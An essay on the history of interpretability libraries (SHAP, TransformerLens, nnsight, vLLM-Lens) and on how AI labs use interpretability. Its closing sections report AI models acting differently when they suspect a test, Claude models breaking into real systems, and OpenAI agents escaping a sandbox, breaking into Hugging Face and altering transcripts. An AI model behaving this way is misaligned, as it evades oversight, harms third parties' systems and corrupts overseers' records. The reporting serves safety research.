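The software has also had bugs. In March 2025 SHAP's maintainers corrected wrong values for tree models that handled missing data in newer versions of scikit-learn. In May 2026 they fixed a bug in the version for graphics processors that could send missing values down the wrong branch of a tree. Since 2019 SHAP has been able to check that the scores add up to the prediction, which catches some mistakes. But if a bug swapped the scores for debt and income in the lending example, the total would still be 30 points and the check would pass.

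Researchers rarely test whether explanations help people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI for studies with human participants and found 128. Some of the other papers made no claim about human understanding, so the figure exaggerates the neglect, but 128 is still a small number for a field meant to explain things to people.

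Newer libraries make it easier to check an explanation against the model. One common measure is how quickly the prediction changes as words are removed, starting with the highest-scoring. In *Interpreto*'s comparison of libraries for explaining language models, Interpreto and Captum offer such measures, but SHAP, the most popular, does not.

### When a rough explanation is enough

Defenders of LIME and SHAP can answer that most users never wanted a full account of how a model works. An engineer who has just trained a model wants to know whether anything is obviously wrong with the data, and a rough answer in a few seconds can tell her. With the newsgroup classifier, for example, once LIME had highlighted the headers, anyone could delete them, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy fell. The explanation only had to suggest where to look. Bhatt and colleagues found companies using explanations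 in a similar way.

The defence is strongest for faults that a person would recognise on sight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a misleading cue, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some methods also highlighted cues that the model was not using. A chart that shows no problem is therefore weak evidence that the data are clean, though one that shows a problem is still worth investigating.

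*Interpreto* describes a similar failure in an invented scenario. A developer checks an emotion classifier with a version of SHAP, and the highlighted words look sensible, but many predictions are wrong. The developer has to switch to another kind of explanation and make further checks to find the fault, which is that two data sources number the emotions differently.

Some companies need to document a model's decisions more than they need to understand them. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and Shapley values offer a consistent way to rank those reasons. For a tree model, lenders can compute Shapley values exactly and get the same answer every time. But the law also requires the reasons to be accurate, and in a 2022 circular the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that lenders who use such after-the-fact explanations must be able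 to validate them, which may not be possible for complex models. A dishonest lender could also use a classifier like Slack and colleagues' to produce false reasons that look acceptable.

The research does not seem to have reduced demand. SHAP's downloads grew by more than half between the spring of 2025 and May 2026, years after most of these studies appeared. Researchers left TensorFlow 1 partly because it made their mistakes hard to find, a problem they met every day. Users of an interpretability library can rarely trace a problem back to a wrong explanation, because its chart looks as convincing as a correct one. They could judge whether SHAP was quick, easy and compatible with their models, but they had little means of judging whether its explanations were right. An interpretability library can therefore reach routine use before its results are reliable, so high adoption is not evidence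 of reliability.

Developers can get better evidence by testing a library on models for which they already know the answer. Interpreto's developers test theirs on small models they build by hand, so they know in advance which words should score highest.

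## Libraries for looking inside language models, 2021 to 2026

Most of SHAP needs only a model's predictions, so it survived the change of framework that ended Lucid. Studying how a language model arrives at an answer requires its activations, and therefore software that depends on the model's internal code. That code differs between model families, and new families appear every few months, so most of the work on these libraries since 2021 has gone into supporting them.

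### From Garcon to TransformerLens

Anthropic built an early tool of this kind, Garcon, for its own researchers. As *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains, a researcher can attach PyTorch hooks to a small model in a notebook, but this method stops working when a model is large enough to occupy several computers.

With Garcon, the researcher starts a server that loads the model, then connects to it from a notebook. The server lists named points in the model. The researcher writes a short Python function, attaches it to one of these points, and sends it to the server with some text. The function runs on the server, where it can save the activation at that point, replace it, or reduce it to a summary. For example, a function can track each neuron's ten strongest activations while millions of texts pass through the model. Sending every activation back to the notebook would be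 orders of magnitude slower.

Garcon took about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on software that Anthropic already had for running large models. Anthropic's interpretability researchers soon used it for nearly everything, and other teams adopted it. It also helped with models small enough to fit in a notebook, because a server could keep a popular model loaded and researchers got their first chart sooner. Like rr at Mozilla, Garcon took few resources to build, and its developers worked alongside its users. Anthropic published the design but not the code, which was closely tied to its own models and machines.

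Neel Nanda, one of Garcon's authors, later left Anthropic to do independent research. In TransformerLens's README, he recalls becoming "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Good free software existed for using and training models, but little existed for studying their internals. His own library, TransformerLens, borrowed heavily from Garcon's interface. Its repository dates from August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens*. It was first called EasyTransformer, according to the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. Nanda aimed it at people outside the big laboratories, since many open questions needed only a small model and a free online notebook.

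Teaching material probably helped TransformerLens spread. ARENA, a popular set of interpretability tutorials, uses the library for its exercises, so newcomers learn it along with the methods.

### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

Hugging Face's Transformers library contains the code for most open language models, but each model family names its parts differently. In GPT-2, for example, the layers are at `model.transformer.h`, while in Meta's Llama models they are at `model.model.layers` (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). An experiment written for one fails on the other until somebody changes the names.

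Nanda wrote a new implementation of the transformer for TransformerLens, with a hook at every point of interest. The library loaded each model's published parameters into this implementation, so the hooks had the same names for every model. But somebody had to add each new model family by hand and reproduce every detail of the original.

Llama shows how easily a detail can go wrong. To keep track of word order, a Llama model rotates pairs of numbers in each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens). The angle depends on the token's position:

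angle = m × b^(−2i/d)

Here m is the position, i is the number of the pair, d is how many numbers the head has for each token, and b is a constant called the base. Llama 2 uses a base of 10,000 and Llama 3.1 uses 500,000. For the tenth token and the pair a quarter of the way along (i = d/8), the angle is 1 radian with a base of 10,000 and 0.38 radians with a base of 500,000. Llama 3.1 also slows some rotations to handle long texts.

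TransformerLens' *Releases* show that version 2.8.1 added this adjustment and set the correct base for Llama 3.1 in October 2024, three months after Meta released the models. Version 2.9.0 brought several other models closer to Hugging Face's versions in November, and version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's rotations again in 2025. Wrong angles do not cause a crash, and the model can still write plausible text, so a researcher may be studying a slightly different model without knowing it.

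TransformerLens also changed some internal values by design. Suppose a model normalises a value to 2, then multiplies it by a learned scale of 3 and a weight of 0.5, which gives 3. By default, TransformerLens merged the scale into the weight and multiplied 2 by 1.5, which gives the same result in one fewer step. This simplifies some analyses, but a hook just before the weight records 6 in the original model and 2 in the simplified one.

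nnsight, from a group led by researchers at Northeastern University, wraps the original code instead. Its user writes an experiment inside a `with` block:

```
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    hidden = model.model.layers[5].output.save()
```

Hugging Face's own code runs the model, so the values match the original's, and nobody has to reimplement a new model family before using it. But users have to learn Hugging Face's names and adapt when its code changes.

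One such change came in 2025, with version 4.54 of Transformers. Llama's layers had returned a container whose first item held the activations for all the prompts. They now returned the activations directly. Take a line of code that is meant to get the last token's activation for every prompt:

```
last = model.model.layers[5].output[0][:, -1]
```

In the old version, `[0]` takes the activations out of their container and `[:, -1]` picks the last token of each prompt. In the new one, `[0]` picks the first prompt and `[:, -1]` picks the last number in each of its tokens' activations. The code runs without an error in both versions, and Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

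His library, nnterp, is a thin layer over nnsight that leaves the original code in place and gives its parts standard names. This is how each library refers to the model's state after block 5:

| Library | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| nnsight | `model.transformer.h[5].output` | `model.model.layers[5].output` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[5]` | `model.layers_output[5]` |
| TransformerLens 2 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |
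| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |

When nnterp loads a model, it checks that the activations have the expected shapes and that changing them changes the output. These checks caught the problem with version 4.54 on the first day. Despite its standard names, nnterp still relies on the name of a variable inside Hugging Face's code to read a model's attention weights, and Dumas warns that a new release could break this.

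### TransformerLens 3.0

In April 2026, TransformerLens switched from reimplementing models to running Hugging Face's code. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding new models the biggest problem of the earlier versions. The new version connects Hugging Face's code to TransformerLens's hooks through an adapter, which records where to find each part of the models in a given family. Developers now write one adapter per architecture instead of a new implementation.

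Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and some 9,000 models, including a few, such as Mamba, that are not transformers. The number of architectures, which roughly doubled, is a better measure of the work than the number of models, because thousands of models on Hugging Face are retrained copies of a few well-known ones, and a single adapter covers all the copies.

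Most old programs still run because the old hook names work as aliases for the new ones and the old way of loading models is still available, though Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. The new loader keeps the original parameters, so a researcher who needs the simplified ones has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Without that call, a probe trained on the old activations might give wrong answers on the new ones. The developers also dropped a few loading options, including the one that split a model across several GPUs, and had no tested replacement at launch.

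Like PyTorch 2, the redesign let most users keep their existing code and left the difficult work to the developers, but TransformerLens had far fewer of them. In *TransformerLens 2.0* (2024), the maintainer Bryce Meyer reported that missing models were among the most common complaints from the dozen or so users he had spoken to. He listed three possible solutions, starting with a general wrapper for Hugging Face models, but thought that probably none would work out. The wrapper arrived two years later; users had made clear what they wanted, but the project was short of people to build it.

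Automatic tests compare each adapter's output with that of the Hugging Face model, and the project publishes which models have passed. According to the README, the main test suite does not cover Mamba, which has separate tests. Matching outputs show that the right model is running, but not that every hook is in the right place, because a hook that only records an activation leaves the output unchanged wherever it is. For example, if an adapter labels the value after a normalisation step as the value before it, the outputs will still match, but the researcher will read the wrong numbers.

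### Four lead maintainers in four years

Nanda handed TransformerLens to Joseph Bloom, who is listed as maintainer in an older README stored by Ecosyste.ms. Bloom asked Meyer, a software engineer, to take over in the spring of 2024. Meyer began part-time, and in his first month he and about 20 contributors dealt with every open pull request, some of which had gone unanswered for a long time. He also promised that code written for one 2.x release would run on all later 2.x releases. Earlier releases had renamed things without warning, and Meyer did not know how many.

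piwheels' *transformer-lens* lists 25 releases between June 2024 and June 2025, most of them small. Meyer later needed to step back, and Jonah Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026. Larson had known Meyer from an earlier job and had started contributing only the previous autumn.

These handovers went better than SHAP's, which left users without a release for more than a year. But each successor was somebody the previous maintainer happened to know. If Larson had been busy that winter, version 3.0 might still be unfinished. PyTorch, by contrast, could continue without Chintala because Meta employed many other people who knew the code, and scikit-learn has 19 maintainers.

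### The surrounding tools and their funders

Several other projects do things that TransformerLens doesn't. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), at Northeastern, runs large open models on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment with the nnsight library, sends it to NDIF and gets the results back, much as Anthropic's staff did with Garcon. The US National Science Foundation gave NDIF $9 million in 2024. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published pyvene, also in 2024. Its users describe where and how to intervene in a model, and the library attaches the hooks.

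SAELens trains and analyses sparse autoencoders. Bloom and David Chanin maintain it, according to PyPI's *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. TransformerLens briefly had its own class for sparse autoencoders, but Meyer removed it in 2.0 and sent users to SAELens. This was a rare case of two projects agreeing on how to divide the work.

Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up a model's features and test them without writing code. Its founder, Johnny Lin, released the software and four terabytes of data in March 2025 (Lin, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, 2025). Circuit-tracer, a library that draws graphs of some of the internal steps a model took to reach an answer, followed two months later. Participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic led the work with Decode Research, and Neuronpedia displays the graphs (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*,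 2025). By January 2026, Neuronpedia was also working with Google DeepMind and NDIF (Neuronpedia, *The Residual Stream*).

The newest project, Murano, came from the Technical University of Darmstadt in August 2026 and tries to join these pieces. A researcher lists the steps of an experiment in order, such as loading prompts, recording activations, changing some of them and measuring the effect. Murano passes the results from one step to the next, so the researcher does not have to convert them between libraries. Its developers took the idea partly from scikit-learn.

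*MURANO* tests its library by repeating a well-known study of how GPT-2 works out which person a sentence refers to. The main code took 17 statements, compared with 35 in nnsight alone. The repeat found the same five attention heads as the original study, though a further result held for only two of the three heads tested. *MURANO* does not report whether researchers work faster or make fewer mistakes with the library.

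German federal and state bodies funded Murano. Neither Meyer nor Larson named a funder for TransformerLens in their announcements. Grants and fellowships can fund a new tool, but they end, and these libraries have no equivalent of the chip makers that fund PyTorch to support them afterwards.

### A thousand times smaller than PyTorch

The catalogue DepScope lists weekly downloads for scikit-learn, PyTorch, TransformerLens, SAELens and nnsight. The figures for TransformerLens and nnsight date from 30 April 2026, and the others from some time in 2026.

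| Package | Downloads a week |
|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 45.7 million |
| PyTorch | 19.8 million |
| TransformerLens | 19,350 |
| SAELens | 18,241 |
| nnsight | 6,807 |

These counts are rough and include automated downloads. PyPI Stats' *torch* page lists 57.1 million PyTorch downloads over 30 days in May 2026, or about 13 million a week. That is several hundred to a thousand times as many as TransformerLens has. Captum, with 108,000 a week in the same catalogue, has more than five times as many downloads as TransformerLens.

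The true number of TransformerLens users may be smaller still. SAELens depends on TransformerLens, so a fresh installation of SAELens usually downloads both. If most SAELens downloads come from fresh installations, they could account for nearly all TransformerLens downloads. Mirrors probably inflate the SAELens count too, since it had 239 published versions for them to copy.

Downloads have grown fast from a low base. nnsight had 2,970 downloads a month in June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *nnsight*, and about ten times that in April 2026. SAELens had 2,577 a month in June 2024 (Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens*) and 16,800 by April 2025 (Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*). DepScope's figure for SAELens comes to nearly 80,000 a month.

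The gap in contributors is narrower. SAELens had 50 contributors by December 2024, in its first year, according to Snyk's *sae-lens*. Three years after its first public release, scikit-learn had 183 contributors and, like SAELens, few paid developers. PyTorch had 4,138 between 2020 and 2023, about a third of them at Meta. SAELens does not look unusually small for its age, but scikit-learn already had a full-time developer paid by Inria at that stage.

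### What the libraries share and what they duplicate

Nearly all these libraries rely on Hugging Face's Transformers, which has 3,832 contributors (Trendshift) and about 32 million downloads a week (PyPI Stats). They also build on each other. For example, Murano uses nnterp, which uses nnsight, which runs Transformers, which runs PyTorch. This saves work, but a change in Transformers, like the one in version 4.54, can cause problems in Murano, three levels up.

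Interpretability projects share a few conventions. Neuronpedia publishes a file format for circuit graphs and a checker that reports errors in them (Neuronpedia), so other people's tools can produce graphs that the site can display. But the libraries have no common interface like scikit-learn's `fit` and `predict`, which rival developers adopted without being asked. TransformerLens, nnterp and Murano each use their own names for the same points in a model, so a researcher who moves between them has to translate the names.

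The most obvious duplication is in access to activations, which TransformerLens, nnsight, nnterp and pyvene all provide. Two newer tools provide it for fast serving software. When a new model family appears, developers of several libraries may each have to locate its parts. Tools for learning features or concepts from activations also overlap. *Interpreto*'s comparison lists four other packages that do this, and Interpreto itself relies on one of them for most of its methods.

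Some of this competition has been useful. nnsight had shown that wrapping was practical before TransformerLens adopted it. Independent versions can also be checked against each other, which helps because a wrong activation looks much like a right one. When Lin's team compared their new engine with others on more than 50 models, they found and helped fix several errors in the other engines. So two or three independent ways of reading activations are worth having, but a sixth would probably add little unless it served models or users that the others don't.

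### Would support in vLLM matter more than another library?

vLLM, which runs a trained model for many users at once, is much faster than Hugging Face's own code. Speed matters because some research needs enormous amounts of data. To study Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open model, the interpretability company Goodfire had to record activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up 33 terabytes. At 100 tokens a second the job would have lasted almost a year. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* recommends vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, for such work.

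In April 2026 the UK government released vLLM-Lens, an add-on for vLLM that can record or change a model's activations. vLLM processes tokens from several requests in one pass, so the add-on tracks which activations belong to which request. It can then record or change the activations for one request without affecting the others.

Its developers timed it recording one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model across 1,000 answers. It was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's code, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's own vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, and about 20% slower than vLLM with no recording. They ran the test on the machines they had tuned it for. They also found that an upcoming version of nnsight matched its speed on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. In another test, they ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter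 model, in under four and a half minutes.

A model's size can affect what researchers find as well as how long they wait for results. *vLLM-Lens* cites a study that found signs of evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models. Researchers using a library that handles only small models would have missed this.

Neuronpedia released its own tool, interp-engine, in August. It also runs on vLLM by default and offers 34 standard points in each model, whereas vLLM-Lens reaches only the running state between layers. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's code for one large model. All of Neuronpedia's public services now use interp-engine.

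Both are still separate from vLLM and have to keep up with its changes. The vLLM option in nnsight 0.6.3 accepts only one version of vLLM, so its users can't run models that need a newer one. If vLLM's developers maintained a set of named points, they could test them with every release, and all the libraries could use them. According to Lin, vLLM already gives access to the state between layers. A foundation also supports it, and companies already use it to serve their models. Facebook's developers started fixing Infer's warnings when they appeared in a tool the developers already used, and a probe inside vLLM would have a similar advantage over one in a separate notebook.

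vLLM gets much of its speed from merging operations, and merged operations never write some intermediate values to memory. Exposing all 34 points might slow down users who don't use them, so vLLM's maintainers could reasonably agree to a few and refuse the rest. A few would be enough for probes and for steering, which means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction. For this kind of work on large models, official support in vLLM would probably help more than another library. It would help much less with teaching or detailed studies of small models, where researchers want to be able to change any part of the model and speed is a minor concern.

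### Coding agents as contributors

AI coding agents could ease the shortage of labour. Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude to draft an adapter from an architecture's name, and he hopes eventually to automate the whole job. The task suits an agent because the draft can be tested against the original model. Somebody still has to check that the hooks are in the right places, as with adapters that people write. Lin built interp-engine with AI help, which he says he directed and checked carefully.

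The vLLM-Lens developers found that agents could add new hooks to the library's small code base fairly easily, but struggled to understand the internal code of vLLM, which has little documentation on add-ons.

Agents also make it easy for strangers to submit bad code. Edward Yang, who set up PyTorch's rota for sorting bug reports, writes in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* that many maintainers feel overwhelmed by poor AI-written proposals. Some projects now refuse all outside contributions, and others are quick to ban people.

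Yang advises protecting maintainers' attention. If the idea behind a proposal is good, a maintainer should take it over and have an agent finish it rather than wait weeks for the author. A stranger should get one chance, and the maintainer should send back a confusing proposal without trying to work it out. He admits that this is hard on beginners, who used to learn from patient reviews, but points out that they can now ask an agent their questions.

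His experience comes from PyTorch, which attracts far more outside contributors than any interpretability library. Larson does not mention a flood of contributions, and wrote in April that he was "very pleased" with the number. Small libraries also have more to lose from turning contributors away. SHAP recovered because its owner let in volunteers he had not recruited, and Larson went from new contributor to main maintainer within months. A project with one or two maintainers may need to find its next maintainer among the people who send in code.

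### Agents as users

Some developers already expect agents to be among their main users. Lin writes that people will use interp-engine "via your AI/agents", by adding a line to the agents' instructions. Nous Research's *Saelens* is a set of directions that an agent loads to learn to train sparse autoencoders with SAELens.

An agent needs different things from a library than a student does. It can look up Hugging Face's names for a new model in seconds, or write the hooks itself, so standard names and short commands don't save it much time. It gains more from checks that stop the program when something is wrong. An agent that runs 200 experiments overnight with the faulty line from version 4.54 would produce 200 wrong results before anyone looked at them. Tests against the original model may therefore become the main reason to use a library rather than let an agent write its own code.

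Agents will probably soon run these libraries more often than people do, because most of the work is repeating similar experiments on many layers and prompts. No public count separates agents' use from people's. Agents often start each job on a clean machine and reinstall their packages, which adds to the download count. A tenfold rise in TransformerLens downloads next year could therefore mean ten times as many researchers, or the same researchers using agents.

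## Interpretability at work in laboratories and companies, 2023 to 2026

Download counts suggest that people run the interpretability libraries for language models, but not that anyone uses the output to make decisions. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that engineers with real systems to fix hardly used interpretability methods because simpler ones worked as well. He wanted researchers to test their tools on tasks engineers would care about, such as finding a fault planted in a network.

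Researchers made few such comparisons until 2025. Those they then made mostly supported Casper, at least for sparse autoencoders.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 sets of texts, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and saved the activation at the last token. They trained an ordinary probe to answer the question from the activation itself. For comparison, they used a sparse autoencoder to convert the activation into features and trained a second probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

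Anyone who tries enough methods will find one that looks good by luck. The researchers therefore compared two imagined engineers, who each pick the probe that does best on practice data and then use it on new data. The first chooses from five standard kinds of probe, and the second can also choose a sparse-autoencoder probe. The second engineer picked the sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 questions and did slightly worse on average than the first.

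Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the features helped when data were poor. They cut the training examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. The features brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than an ordinary probe when the new texts differed from the training texts. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

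The study also shows that a weak comparison can make a new method look better than it is. Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for sparse autoencoders when a probe could use every token in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the features beat an ordinary last-token probe 19.6% of the time. Once the ordinary probe could use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7%. This criticism came from inside the field, as the study's senior author, Neel Nanda, wrote TransformerLens and by then led interpretability research at Google DeepMind.

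Nanda's team published a similar result in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team tested how well probes detected harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike the training examples. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, but probes built from a few sparse-autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar messages. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

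Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, added a second task, steering a model so that it brings a chosen concept into its answers. They took 500 concepts from the labels that Neuronpedia's software had given to sparse-autoencoder features. While two Gemma models answered ordinary requests, each method tried to work the concept in. Another language model then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the request (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

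score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer rated zero on any criterion scores zero. A method therefore cannot win by making the model produce incoherent text about the Golden Gate Bridge.

The strongest of the simple detection methods takes the average activation over texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average over texts that do not, which gives a direction. Researchers detect the concept by measuring how far a new activation points in that direction, and they steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations.

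| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | – | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the study's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
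| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, so with an average of 0.165, at most one answer in six earned any points. A program that only counted words detected concepts far better than a feature chosen by its label. When the researchers ignored the labels and used examples to find the best feature (last row), detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. This suggests that many labels were wrong or too narrow, which would explain part of the gap in detection. The benchmark also introduced its own method, which did well on it, so there is reason for some caution about the ranking, but not about plain prompting's lead.

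Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. With a better procedure for choosing and labelling features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's performance on it. But LoRA was well behind prompting in Wu and colleagues' results. The new procedure also needs labelled examples, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary, so an engineer who already knows which concept she wants still has little reason to start with a sparse autoencoder.

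### When nobody knows what to look for

All these tests began with a named concept and examples of it. That suits probes, which are trained on examples, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they favour need the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied to the critics in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. When nobody has thought of a problem, there are no collected examples to train a probe on, but a sparse autoencoder may already have a feature for it.

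Kantamneni and colleagues found a flaw in one of their datasets, which mixed text by people with text by ChatGPT, by examining the feature that best separated the two. The feature responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a probe could score well without learning anything about writing style. But the researchers then found that they could have discovered the flaw by running an ordinary probe over millions of words and seeing what it responded to.

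Anthropic uses features in this exploratory way. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying, look for the important features active in it, and then use those features as probes on other transcripts. The update calls the work "unwieldy". A sparse autoencoder lists features separately for every token, so a 1,000-token answer with 50 active features per token would give 50,000 entries to read, most of them about grammar or particular words.

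One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before looking for features, which would leave 50 entries. In Anthropic's example, a model wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest token-by-token features concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But the averaged features were less precise. The judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using them, compared with 95% using the token-by-token features.

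A newer method produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the words must have carried much of its information. The training rewards only the rebuilding, so nothing in it directly requires an explanation to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. (Kantamneni, whose study had found so little use for sparse autoencoders, had by now joined Anthropic.)

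They also gave the method to AI agents asked to find what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the explanations did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the misbehaving model's training data. This experiment is closer to Casper's test than most earlier work because it has a known answer, a practical aim and a comparison with other approaches. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than an accidental one.

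Exploration may not need a second network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses a model's own neurons, chosen by what makes them respond and what they add to the output. On open models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in retrained models. Simpler methods again tend to do better when labels exist, so the argument for looking inside a model is strongest when labels are unavailable.

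### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer networks. The team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own, and said that most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, that of large models acting over many steps in complex environments.

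The team now judges a project by a proxy task, a test that shows whether the work is making progress. The team's examples include discovering the hidden goal of a model trained to have one, and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and design something new only when those fail. Casper had asked for much the same thing almost three years earlier.

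Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning.

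The two teams' reasons partly conflict. Google DeepMind lists reading a model's written reasoning among the simple methods to try first, but Lindsey expects that method to get worse as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If this continues, interpretability tools could become more useful without improving, because reading the written reasoning will work less well. In that case, the 2025 comparisons, made on small models and short texts, would understate the tools' value.

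Anthropic and Google DeepMind both still support basic research. Anthropic lists the basic science of how models think and generalise among its directions, and Google DeepMind allows curiosity-driven projects if they have a time limit and end with a practical test. The worry is that an 18-month deadline rules out questions that take longer to answer, including whether the field's tools are based on a mistake.

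Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic evidence came mainly from flaws in one old image network and from weak tools. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could understand in that network's last layer. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

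If he is right, researchers can study the original network directly, and much of the software for training sparse autoencoders is unnecessary. Proxy tasks probably would not have revealed this, because a better sparse autoencoder would have looked like progress. His essay presents an informal working hypothesis, and The Information has described the research as controversial. Shone and Dunlap's results give the hypothesis some support, but also show that a neuron people can understand is not necessarily the best detector.

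### Who relies on the results

Anthropic's pre-release model checks are the best-documented case. Nanda (2025) opens his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with one of them. During safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Anthropic's researchers found internal signals associated with this suspicion, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. The model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests, though in most cases no more than earlier models had. In the review of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method revealed further cases in which the model judged that it was being tested without saying so.

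The staff who must decide how far to trust the safety tests rely on internal analysis, and they have faced the same question with one model after another. By that measure, internal analysis has become a normal step in their work. The evidence is weaker for the other two parts of the test for routine use. Anthropic's researchers both build the tools and write up the findings, and publishing a finding in a safety assessment does not show that the company would have held back the model because of it.

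Researchers also use interpretability to investigate incidents. During security tests in 2026, several Claude models broke into real computer systems after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Lindsey cites this investigation as an example of his team's recent work, and says such inquiries often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A model that truly mistook a real system for a simulated one needs a different fix from one that ignored the warning signs. The investigators also had transcripts, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much studying the activations added.

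OpenAI's investigation of a similar incident had no such evidence. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of those METR evaluated. METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

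This is evidence against routine use at one of the largest laboratories as late as the summer of 2026. It also partly supports Casper, because OpenAI said that a simple method, its current system for monitoring written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

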